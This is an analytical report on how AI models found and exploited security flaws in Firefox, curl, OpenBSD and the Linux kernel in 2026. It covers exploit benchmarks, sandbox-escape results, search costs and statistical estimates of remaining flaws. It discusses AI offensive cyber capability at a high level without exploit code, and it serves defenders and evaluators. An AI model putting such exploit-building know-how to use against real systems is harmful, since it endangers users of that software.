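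### Why the batches do not rank the models

The number of flaws each search found depends on much besides the model. Mozilla had fixed most of the flaws from each search before the next one began, so Mythos Preview could not be credited with flaws that Opus 4.6 had already reported, and GPT-6 Cyber was left with those that both had missed. The three teams also used different scaffolds and probably spent very different amounts. The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 therefore does not show that Firefox is running out of them or that GPT-6 Cyber is worse at finding them.

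Counting CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, would make the comparison worse. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for the Opus 4.6 flaws, but it normally bundles flaws that its own staff find, and in Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVEs. Those 316 include flaws that Mozilla found by fuzzing and manual inspection, so that total also differs from the 271 it announced.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside researchers reported 41 of them, and 271 were the announced Mythos Preview finds. Mozilla's own staff found the other 111, which it divides roughly into thirds of about 37 bugs each: further Mythos Preview finds fixed in other releases, finds by other models, and finds by other techniques such as fuzzing. These other techniques alone accounted for more fixes in April than all sources did in a typical month of the previous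 year. Fuzzing had not suddenly improved, so part of the rise probably came from the attention Mozilla was giving security bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### Mozilla's argument that defenders can find every flaw

Mozilla's April post also contains the strongest public case that a search of this kind can be completed. It begins with why attackers have had the advantage until now. A browser is too large to defend completely with the older tools, and an attacker needs only one weakness. Browser makers therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them.

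That advantage depended on a gap between what machines and people could find. Fuzzers cover some parts of the code poorly. Elite researchers find flaws there by reasoning through the source, but such researchers are few and the work is slow. An attacker can spend months of expert time on a single flaw, while a defender has to protect the whole browser. If a model can find whatever an expert can find, discovery becomes easy for the defender too, and the attacker gains less from spending months on one flaw. Mozilla reported that it had seen no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not.

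Mozilla doubts that stronger models will discover kinds of flaw that nobody can yet imagine. Its engineers had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and they expect this to continue because people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about its correctness. They conclude that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are beginning to be able to find them all.

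Firefox's defects are finite, as they are in any program of limited length. The evidence from April is much weaker support for the claim that defenders can find them all. Mozilla examined only bugs its tools had found, and the fact that an expert could understand those bugs afterwards does not show that the undiscovered ones are equally easy to recognise. A searcher that can handle every category of flaw can still miss individual examples of each.

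Firefox also keeps changing. Suppose that each release adds b new flaws and that defenders then find and repair a share q of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at

b(1 − q)/q.

If each release adds 10 flaws and the search finds half of those present, the number left after each round settles at 10. If the search finds 90%, it settles at about one. It reaches zero only if the search misses nothing. This calculation is optimistic because it treats all flaws as equally easy to find, whereas flaws that the defenders' model cannot recognise would accumulate from one release to the next.

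Mozilla's plans address part of this. In May it said that it intended to scan each code change as programmers submit it, which would catch some new flaws before they reached users. Mozilla can also redesign Firefox to remove whole groups of flaws. For example, Firefox's sandbox confines the code that handles a web page, so that an attacker who takes over that code does not gain control of the computer. After researchers escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with objects in the browser's privileged process, Mozilla locked those objects by default. The logs of later AI searches contained many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the new design had blocked.

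According to a footnote in the April post, if AI writes more of the code, programs may grow beyond human understanding, and their bugs could become more complex as fast as the ability to find them improves, or faster. Mozilla considers it essential to keep critical software understandable.

In May the team wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, so a further batch in November does not refute its forecast. The batch does show that the team was not close to finding them all in April.

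### Where the November flaws came from

Three explanations could account for the 81 new flaws, and each could apply to some of them. The earlier models may have examined the code and missed the flaws, which would be a limit of skill. Programmers may have introduced the flaws after the spring searches. Or OpenAI's researchers may have searched more widely, in files that the earlier searches had skipped or had covered in only a few runs.

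New code is unlikely to explain most of the 81 flaws. Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws in 2025, since 14 were almost a fifth of that year's total. If all 81 had entered Firefox in the roughly seven months after April, the browser would have gained such flaws about twice as fast as Mozilla fixed them in 2025. That is possible, because Mozilla may fix a flaw long after it is introduced. But the bugs that Mozilla chose to publish from the spring searches include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20, so the browser held old flaws as well as recent ones.

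There is better evidence for a wider search. In May, Mozilla was still scanning mainly particular files and functions, chosen by human judgement and automated signals, so flaws elsewhere could have survived without any model having examined them closely. Other people also kept finding flaws through the summer. Mozilla credited several outside researchers with high-severity flaws in both its 16 June advisory for Firefox 152 (Mozilla, 2026) and its 21 July advisory for Firefox 153 (Mozilla, 2026). In its 18 August advisory for Firefox 154 (Mozilla, 2026), it credited an OpenAI researcher, Amy Burnett, with at least two memory errors in the JavaScript engine, months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. The entries name who reported each flaw but not the tools involved, so they cannot be used to compare models.

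The main evidence for a skill limit is Grinstead's statement that Mozilla had hardened Firefox with several generations of leading models before GPT-6 Cyber found more bugs. OpenAI also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously thought. This too suggests a difference in skill, because those bugs had already been found, so neither new code nor a wider search can explain the result. However, it reflects the ability to work out what a bug allows rather than to find it, and people may not have spent long on that question before, since Mozilla generally does not build exploits to rate its bugs.

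Mozilla and OpenAI could settle much of this with records they probably have, most usefully the date each flaw entered the code, the files the earlier models had searched, and the number of runs spent on each file. A controlled test would settle more by giving Mythos Preview the spring version of the files that contained the 81 flaws, with the same scaffold and budget that GPT-6 Cyber had.

| Explanation | When the flaw entered the code | Earlier searches of the same file | Mythos Preview with GPT-6 Cyber's scaffold and budget |
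|---|---|---|---|
| Skill limit | Before the spring searches | Many runs, no report | Still misses the flaw |
| New code | After the spring searches | Could not have found it | Not applicable to the spring version |
| Wider search | Before the spring searches | Few runs or none | Finds the flaw |

Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. Once it makes the reports on the 81 flaws public, outsiders can trace when each one entered the code. The other records would still have to come from the companies.

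A different experiment would estimate how many flaws remain. Two models would independently search the same old version of Firefox, and the testers would count the flaws that both found. If the first model finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, a standard estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. Suppose GPT-6 Cyber searched the same version as Mythos Preview and found 300 flaws, including 200 of Mythos Preview's 271. The estimated total would be 271 × 300/200, or about 407. The two lists together would contain 371 different flaws, so about 36 would still be undiscovered.

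The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one model is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice the same flaws tend to be easy for both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. GPT-6 Cyber's training data might also have included the April fixes. The testers would therefore need flaws whose fixes were not in any model's training data, and two models that search in noticeably different ways.

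The November result shows that Mythos Preview had not found nearly all of Firefox's serious flaws in the April clean-up. It does not show how many of the new flaws Mythos Preview would have found with a larger budget. GPT-6 Cyber may have left behind only a few flaws, or hundreds.

### Turning known Firefox flaws into exploits

Mozilla assigns a high severity rating based on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort. The rating does not mean that anyone has an exploit.

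Opus 4.6 produced its two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost Anthropic about $4,000. The Hacker News reported that a program checked whether each attempt had worked and returned the result to the model so it could keep revising.

Anthropic later made the experiment into a standard test, which Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes. The test uses 50 known vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and each model gets five attempts at each, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits are therefore a 72.4% success rate. In another 29 attempts, the model got as far as controlling some of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. This is an important step towards taking over the program.

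Each attempt starts from a crash that someone has already found, so the test does not measure how well a model finds flaws. Anthropic also removed Firefox's sandbox and other protections, and nobody outside the company has replicated the result. The 181 successes are successful attempts, and several may have exploited the same flaw, because a model may abandon the flaw it was given and use an easier one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ExploitGym, the larger exploit test that Epoch AI included in its index, Mythos Preview took over the target in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them.

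### A harder test on Chrome's engine

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd created ExploitBench, which addresses some of these objections. The model receives a version of Chrome's V8 engine that contains one of 41 known vulnerabilities, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit. Unlike the Firefox test, ExploitBench leaves V8's own sandbox on. The sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, so a bug in V8 does not immediately give an attacker access to the rest of the engine.

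The test divides an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses inside the V8 process). A program checks each capability. For the higher tiers, it repeats the exploit with memory arranged in different ways, so an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails. The test has two versions, and in each a model gets three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. In one version, the scaffold prompts a model that stops early to keep going and warns it when its turns are running out.

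With the two versions combined, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved it on any of them with the same scaffold, though one succeeded on two flaws with its own private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models but sent the full transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. This is better evidence than the Firefox test, where Anthropic chose the task, ran the models and reported the scores.

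The figure of 21 includes every flaw that was exploited in at least one attempt. A flaw that a model exploits in one attempt out of five has a 74% chance of being counted after six attempts. Comparing the 51% of flaws exploited in the Chrome test with the 72.4% of attempts that succeeded in the Firefox test therefore doesn't show which browser is harder to attack.

Mythos Preview also improved on published human work in one case. Public exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, and it wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the plan it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complicated. This is only one exploit, but it is direct evidence that models can go beyond what human experts have already done.

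### Why exploit scores jump

Exploit scores tend to stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise steeply. The Chrome test shows why, because it also records partial progress. All the models that Cheng and colleagues describe could at least reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it, which it did for more than half of the flaws. A test that measured only code execution would have shown no difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, even though Opus 4.6 got further.

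The jump is large because many of the exploits face the same obstacle. In an invented example, an exploit requires a model to complete three ordinary stages and then escape the sandbox. If the model completes each ordinary stage 90% of the time but escapes the sandbox only 1% of the time, it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7% of flaws, which is fewer than one in 41. If the next model is no better at the ordinary stages but escapes the sandbox 70% of the time, it succeeds on 51% of flaws, or about 21 in 41. These numbers fit the result and show how progress on one shared obstacle can produce the whole increase.

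The same mechanism makes it hard to recognise a ceiling in exploit writing. When models repeatedly score zero, they may be unable to do the task at all, or they may lack one ability that a later model will acquire. The test also soon became too easy to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra got a full score on ExploitBench only about four months after Cheng and colleagues reported the result for Mythos Preview.

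### What the missing protections mean

In the version of Firefox that people use, exploiting the JavaScript engine gives an attacker control of only a confined process that handles one website. The attacker usually needs a second vulnerability to escape from that process, and must also overcome the operating system's protections. If a model took over the engine in 72% of attempts but escaped in 5% of those cases, the complete attack would work less than 4% of the time.

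Code execution in the Chrome test is a stronger result, because the model has to defeat V8's sandbox. It is still roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab. The test does not include Chrome's outer sandbox, which separates the tab from the rest of the computer.

Models also reach the test's limit sooner when protections are removed. A more informative test for a ceiling would use the full browser with every protection on and report the success rate for each stage as well as for the complete attack.

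There is evidence that models can carry out every stage. Several of the flaws Mozilla published from its own searches allow an escape from Firefox's sandbox, though the model was allowed to assume it already controlled the sandboxed process. Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They do not name the browser, and one success does not show how often the model would succeed.

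## curl and OpenBSD: audited code in which a strong model found little

If vulnerabilities can become scarce, that should happen first in code that skilled people have searched for decades. curl, a data-transfer library, runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its lead developer estimates that tens of billions of copies exist. OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview searched both and found far less of consequence than it had in Firefox. These two results are the best public evidence that a strong model can come close to a ceiling set by the software itself, though later searches of the same code have weakened that evidence.

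### One scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described the scan on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never got access. Someone who had access, whom he does not name, ran the model on curl for him, and he received the report on 6 May.

The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and a main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source. The model also worked through curl's list of past vulnerabilities, looking for similar mistakes elsewhere. It used no conventional static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. Stenberg does not give the number of runs or the cost.

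The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug. The scan found no memory errors that endangered security, but it reported about twenty ordinary bugs, hardly any of them false alarms.

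Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools, though he thought it might be slightly better. But it could find only what those tools had missed, and they had already found the easier flaws. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI systems from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The code had also been through years of fuzzing and several paid audits.

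Stenberg expected better tools, and new ways of prompting existing ones, to find more flaws in curl. The single low-severity flaw could mean that curl had few left to find (a supply limit), that this search could not detect the ones that were there (a skill limit), or that one scan was too small an effort.

### What later searches found in curl

Later searches found many more vulnerabilities. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 that year, according to Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner*. stack.watch's public tracker, *Curl Haxx Curl*, lists nine each for 2024 and 2025.

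At least some of the new finds were in code Mythos Preview had scanned. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The bug had been in curl since version 7.44.0, many releases before the scan, and the project received the report on 5 August. Mythos Preview had reported finding no memory errors of this kind, so it had missed at least this one.

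An older flaw had been in curl since March 2001. It let programs reuse an existing connection after the certificate or private key settings had changed, according to Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding it. The project fixed it in version 8.21.0, the first release after the scan. AISLE found six of the vulnerabilities fixed in that release, including another use-after-free that OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* traces to version 7.88.0.

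curl's maintainers rated all three of these flaws low. A more serious one reached them on 15 September. Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and found a use-after-free in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the machine sending the upload. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The project moved its next release forward to 14 October and fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in it as well, as Stenberg announced beforehand.

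The maintainers rated the upload flaw high rather than critical, the next level up, because an attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, among other conditions. An attempted attack would most likely cause a crash. Stenberg does not say when the flaw entered the code, so it may be newer than the May scan. But curl still contained a serious vulnerability after about a year of searching with AI tools.

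curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner. On 5 November Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. He does not know which model Anthropic used.

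The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently begun to reject unlikely problems that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities, so the 11% is not comparable with the one in five that they confirmed in May.

#### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), published on 22 June, describes the company's own programme for open-source software and lists curl among the first participants. The programme gives engineers from the security company Trail of Bits access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, proposed 64 code changes and opened 51 public issues. Neither company gives a separate figure for curl, so the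 published results do not yet show how much Mythos Preview missed there.

Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* provides some evidence about other audited code. It quotes one maintainer whose project had undergone a security audit the year before and countless AI reviews since. The programme found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. Another maintainer reported long-lived flaws that several audits and an extensive search with language models had missed. Trail of Bits chose these anonymous quotations for a page that invites projects to apply, so they are weak evidence of how often such discoveries happen.

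A change of method may explain some of them. The May scan of curl relied on reading code. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, the model set up a fuzzing system instead. In under a day it had built test programs for a dozen entry points. One program imitated an operating system under strain and so reached faulty states that nobody had explored. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks to do the same work.

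#### What the new flaws say about the limit

The later finds show that curl was not nearly free of vulnerabilities in May, but not that Mythos Preview was incapable of finding the rest. The project received hundreds of reports within a few months, and Stenberg writes that AI played some part in every one. Many people using different tools and prompts will find more vulnerabilities than a single scan does, even if none of them has a better model.

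Most of the new vulnerabilities are minor. Over the last few years, the maintainers could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg describes the number of possible combinations as almost infinite. The number of vulnerabilities left in curl therefore depends partly on which bugs the maintainers count as vulnerabilities. Under a strict definition, there may be few left, and a strong model could be close to finding them all even while minor flaws keep turning up.

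Severity scores from outside the project don't reflect this difference. stack.watch gives the August use-after-free a score of 9.1 out of 10, although curl rates it low severity. The upload flaw, which curl rates high, gets a lower score of 8.1.

### OpenBSD

Anthropic searched OpenBSD more thoroughly, or at least published more about the effort. Live in the Future reports that the company ran about 1,000 searches on OpenBSD's TCP code, which manages internet connections, for less than $20,000 in total. The searches produced several dozen findings. The worst, a 27-year-old bug in the code that tracks which data has arrived, let a remote sender crash the machine.

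A crash can take a server offline, but it does not give an attacker control of the machine or reveal its data. Finding a way to cause one is a modest result for 1,000 runs by a model that could write full browser exploits, and it fits OpenBSD's reputation for security. The flaw had also survived 27 years of review in code exposed to the whole internet.

A thousand runs do not fully search a system of this size. If a single run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 runs miss it. The chance is higher if most of those runs cover other files.

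In June, OpenAI announced that its models had found a 23-year-old use-after-free in OpenBSD's semaphores, which programs use to coordinate their work. The company's researchers confirmed that an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could exploit the flaw to take full control, which is much more serious than causing a crash. The flaw was already in OpenBSD when Mythos Preview searched it, so the April results did not include all of its serious vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview may never have examined the semaphore code, which is separate from the TCP code, so it is unclear whether the model overlooked the flaw.

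### AISLE's case for small models

AISLE's discoveries in curl support a different argument about the ceiling. The company's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, holds that the system around a model matters more than the model. If small, cheap models can already detect the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, a stronger model might add little to the search.

To test this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased to small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Random Chaos reports in *Small, Cheap AI Models Match Mythos on Flagship Vulnerability Finds* that all eight models detected the main example from FreeBSD, another operating system. One had only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of text). A slightly larger model reconstructed the core of the 27-year-old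 OpenBSD flaw. Small models also beat most leading ones on a basic test of security reasoning. Fort calls this ability "jagged" because it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price.

AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* adds the example of a 20-billion-parameter IBM model that ranked first at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the underlying type of weakness. This helps defenders, but it involves classifying flaws that someone has already found.

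Critics replied that AISLE had removed most of the difficulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the small models received the relevant code, hints, and a description of the kind of vulnerability to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The commenter also counted correct detections in 18 of 18 trials and false alarms in 12 of 18.

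False alarms on that scale would make a full search almost useless. Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a vulnerability. A model that catches every vulnerability but wrongly flags two thirds of the sound functions would give a person 666 false alarms to check for each real flaw. Eighteen trials are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, but even a rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms per flaw.

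Semgrep's experiment also counts against AISLE's first test, because models far more capable than the eight Fort tested missed both flaws when given the right files but no hints. The experiment covered only two flaws, so it shows that hints can matter a great deal but not how often they do.

AISLE responded by scanning the complete kernels (operating system cores) of FreeBSD and OpenBSD instead of selected pieces of code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner, nano-analyzer, which is a single Python file that sends every part of a program to a model without letting the model plan its own investigation. AISLE reports that cheap models found real bugs, including a flaw that Anthropic had showcased.

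This answers the objection about selected code, but it doesn't show how much checking people must do for each real bug, which determines whether a cheap model is cheap to use. AISLE also knew the showcased flaw was there, because Anthropic had already published it. Fort claims success only for "adequately intelligent" models, conceding that a good system cannot compensate for a model below some level of ability.

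Fort also cites a University of California, Berkeley tally of AI-discovered zero-days. AISLE ranks above Anthropic in four of its eight categories, including the number of zero-days with public identifiers and the number of critical ones. These totals depend on how widely each company searched and how quickly maintainers published the results. In April, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of what Mythos Preview had found, so a count of published flaws put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

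The comparison on curl has a similar weakness. SecurityWeek reports that AISLE's platform had found six curl vulnerabilities that received identifiers in 2026, against Mythos Preview's one. But AISLE had been examining curl for months, while Mythos Preview's result came from a single scan. AISLE also describes its system as independent of any particular model, so the six finds may not have come from a small model.

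AISLE argues convincingly that scaffolds and persistence matter, but less convincingly that model ability does not. If it is right about scaffolds, a plateau in model ability would not immediately stop progress in finding flaws, because people could still build better systems around the models.

### Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

In 2014, long before language models could look for flaws in software, Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, and the security researcher Dan Geer took up the question in his lecture *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. Repairing one vulnerability removes a sixth of the total in a program that has six, but it makes no noticeable difference in a program that has 6,000, because an attacker can easily find another.

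In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla had already looked for signs that searchers were using up the flaws in software. If they were, the rate of discovery for a given version of a program should fall as that version ages. He found no clear evidence of such a fall in public vulnerability records, and therefore doubted that finding and disclosing flaws made software much safer.

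*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD. It traced vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions of the system. Of those vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. The paper found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, though, and half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

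The TCP and semaphore flaws found in 2026 date from about 1999 and 2003 respectively, so both were in OpenBSD while Ozment and Schechter were counting. The flaws could not appear in the study's data because no one had found them yet. The falling rate showed that people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, but it could not show how many harder flaws remained.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected. In a typical year, people outside the group found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities those exploits used. The average exploit and its vulnerability survived for 6.9 years after discovery.

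So little overlap suggests flaws were dense, at least compared with the number people were finding. It could also mean that the private group looked in unusual places or kept the flaws that were hardest to find. All three studies predate current AI tools, which let many people run similar searches of the same code. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the flaws in OSS Scanner's November batch if OSS Scanner had not.

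There seem to be many minor vulnerabilities left in curl but few high-severity ones. The number of minor vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 was nine times the previous year's, and new reports kept arriving, while a year of intensive searching has found very few high-severity ones. OpenBSD is harder to judge because far fewer results have been published.

### Estimating the total from overlap

RAND's comparison uses the same information as the overlap estimate that could help with Firefox, in which two searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common. The formula rests on a simple proportion. If all N flaws in the program are equally easy to find, the second searcher should find the same share of the first searcher's flaws as of all flaws:

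m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, and therefore N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If the first searcher finds 50 flaws and the second finds 40, with 20 in common, the second has found 40% of the first one's flaws. Its 40 flaws should then be about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the searchers have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both searchers. For example, a program might have 50 easy flaws, which each searcher finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. Each searcher would find about 50 flaws, with about 34 in common. The estimate would be 50 × 50/34, or about 74, although the program has 100 flaws.

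Shared blind spots cause a larger error. The table repeats the first example and then adds 100 flaws that neither searcher can recognise.

| | 100 flaws, all within reach | 200 flaws, 100 beyond both searchers |
|---|---|---|
| First searcher finds | 50 | 50 |
| Second searcher finds | 40 | 40 |
| Found by both | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws that really remain | 30 | 130 |

The results are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can reveal the extra 100 flaws. In general, if pᵢ and qᵢ are the two searchers' chances of finding flaw number i, the estimate comes out at roughly

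N / (1 + c/(p̄q̄)),

where p̄ and q̄ are the average chances and c is the covariance between them, which is positive when the same flaws tend to be easy for both searchers. In the second case c/(p̄q̄) equals 1, so the estimate is half the true total.

Language models may well have this problem, because they learn from much of the same public code and the same published vulnerabilities. Two versions of one company's model probably share even more. A better pair would be a language model and a fuzzer, or a model that reads code and one that builds tests. The estimate will instead be too high if one searcher concentrates on OpenBSD's networking code and the other on its semaphores, because they will find few of the same bugs.

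curl's published results do not yet allow a useful estimate. The Mythos Preview scan produced one confirmed vulnerability, so another searcher's list can contain either all of its finds or none. If AISLE's six had included that flaw, the formula would have put curl's total at six, which the following months proved far too low. Better data may come from the project's rule, in force since 26 October, that people must report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Outsiders can now count how often separate reporters send in the same flaw, though they would also need to know which version each reporter searched and with which model.

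## The Linux kernel: a stronger model in the same code

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan described how OpenAI's model o3 found a new vulnerability in the Linux kernel, which controls what each program and user may do. He gave o3 about 12,000 lines from the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and asked it 100 times to look for memory errors. The answers included a flaw he had not known about, in which one connection frees memory that another is still using. o3 had no tools and could not run the code, and it produced roughly 50 false reports for each true one.

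In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's security team searched the kernel with an unreleased model and a far more elaborate system. OpenAI published the results on 4 November without naming the model. A day later it released GPT-6 Cyber and, Help Net Security reports, said its researchers had used this model for the kernel exploits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws, each with an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. These are privilege escalations, so an attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer.

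### From 40 million lines to 948 flaws

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and an ordinary user can reach only some of them. OpenAI first had a group of agents (copies of a model that use tools and work through many steps) select security-relevant files that a user with few rights can reach. They chose 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) reports that this selection cost $3,426, less than ten cents per thousand lines of kernel code. The search that followed cost about $113 per thousand lines. Such a cheap selection may well have missed some code that attackers can reach, and the total excludes any flaws there.

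A second group of agents searched the chosen code for 12 hours and reported 2,308 possible flaws, not counting duplicates. A third group then tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine with a tool that detects memory errors. If a test failed, the agent studied the output, changed the test and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. In 30 hours the agents reproduced 1,724 of the possible flaws, or 74.7%.

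Spider's Web reports that the model had misread the code in only 3.1% of the other 584, or about 18, by assuming something that cannot happen. Some of the rest needed rights that an ordinary user does not have, or conditions that the agents could not recreate in time. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* is therefore too harsh in calling all 584 false positives. By either count, reviewers faced far fewer false alarms than Heelan did a year earlier.

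OpenAI kept 1,238 of the reproduced flaws as candidates for privilege escalation and 313 as candidates for leaking information from memory. Another group of agents tried to exploit them on machines with an ordinary Linux distribution's standard protections switched on. This makes the test more realistic than the Firefox one, for which Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox. The agents demonstrated 291 leaks and produced working exploits for 1,169 of the privilege-escalation candidates, or 94%. Grouping the exploits that relied on the same flaw left 948.

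| Stage | Result | Cost in API credits |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting code | 5,034 targets, 2.8 million lines | $3,426 |
| Searching, 12 hours | 2,308 candidate flaws | $316,549 |
| Reproducing, 30 hours | 1,724 flaws reproduced | $73,330 |
| Writing exploits | 291 leaks, 1,169 privilege escalations | $775,929 |
| Remaining work, including patches | 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws | About $44,000 (by subtraction) |
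| Total | | $1,213,430 |

The total comes to about $1,280 per distinct flaw. Finding and reproducing a flaw cost about $228 on average, and writing exploits took up 64% of the budget. These figures include only OpenAI's API charges, not the time researchers spent building the system and checking its results.

### How many flaws the search left behind

The agents found about one privilege-escalation flaw for every 3,000 lines they searched, which puts the kernel in October among the programs where flaws are plentiful rather than sparse. The average cost of finding a flaw is little help in estimating how many remain. As in the invented program with 100 flaws, the next flaw can cost many times the average, so the cost could have risen steeply towards the end of the search even though OpenAI's average was $1,280.

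The Good-Turing estimate could be more informative, but it requires the number of flaws that were found exactly once. OpenAI's agents removed duplicates before counting the 2,308 candidates, so the count doesn't show which flaws were found only once. If the company published how many agents independently reported each flaw, outsiders could estimate how much more the same model would find in the same files.

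Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers for exploits against a hardened kernel that exposes less code to attack. In a smaller experiment on an adapted version of it, OpenAI's system produced 21 privilege-escalation exploits and 25 demonstrations of leaks in 112 hours, for $32,936. The cost per privilege escalation was about $1,570, only a little more than in the large run. This suggests that such flaws were not scarce in the hardened kernel, since scarcity should have made each exploit cost much more. kernelCTF itself had accepted 26 privilege-escalation exploits for unknown flaws from all participants in 2026, though comparing the two totals assumes that Google would also accept OpenAI's 21.

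There is little sign that OpenAI had reached a cost limit either. The hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single Linux privilege escalation. OpenAI multiplies these prizes by 948 to get a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, though no buyer would pay that much for so many exploits at once. But finding the next flaw would have to cost nearly sixteen times the average to exceed even the lower prize.

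The overlap between different searchers' finds could also bear on how many flaws remain. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, people were already reporting and discussing 299 of the 948 flaws in public, not counting those with patches. If most of these reports came from other searchers, nearly a third of OpenAI's finds overlapped with theirs. In RAND's study of older exploits, outsiders found less than 6% in a typical year. A large overlap would mean that many searchers now work through the same, perhaps limited, supply of findable flaws. However, OpenAI had itself sent hundreds of reports to maintainers, and the published figures do not separate its reports from everyone else's.

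### The comparison with earlier models

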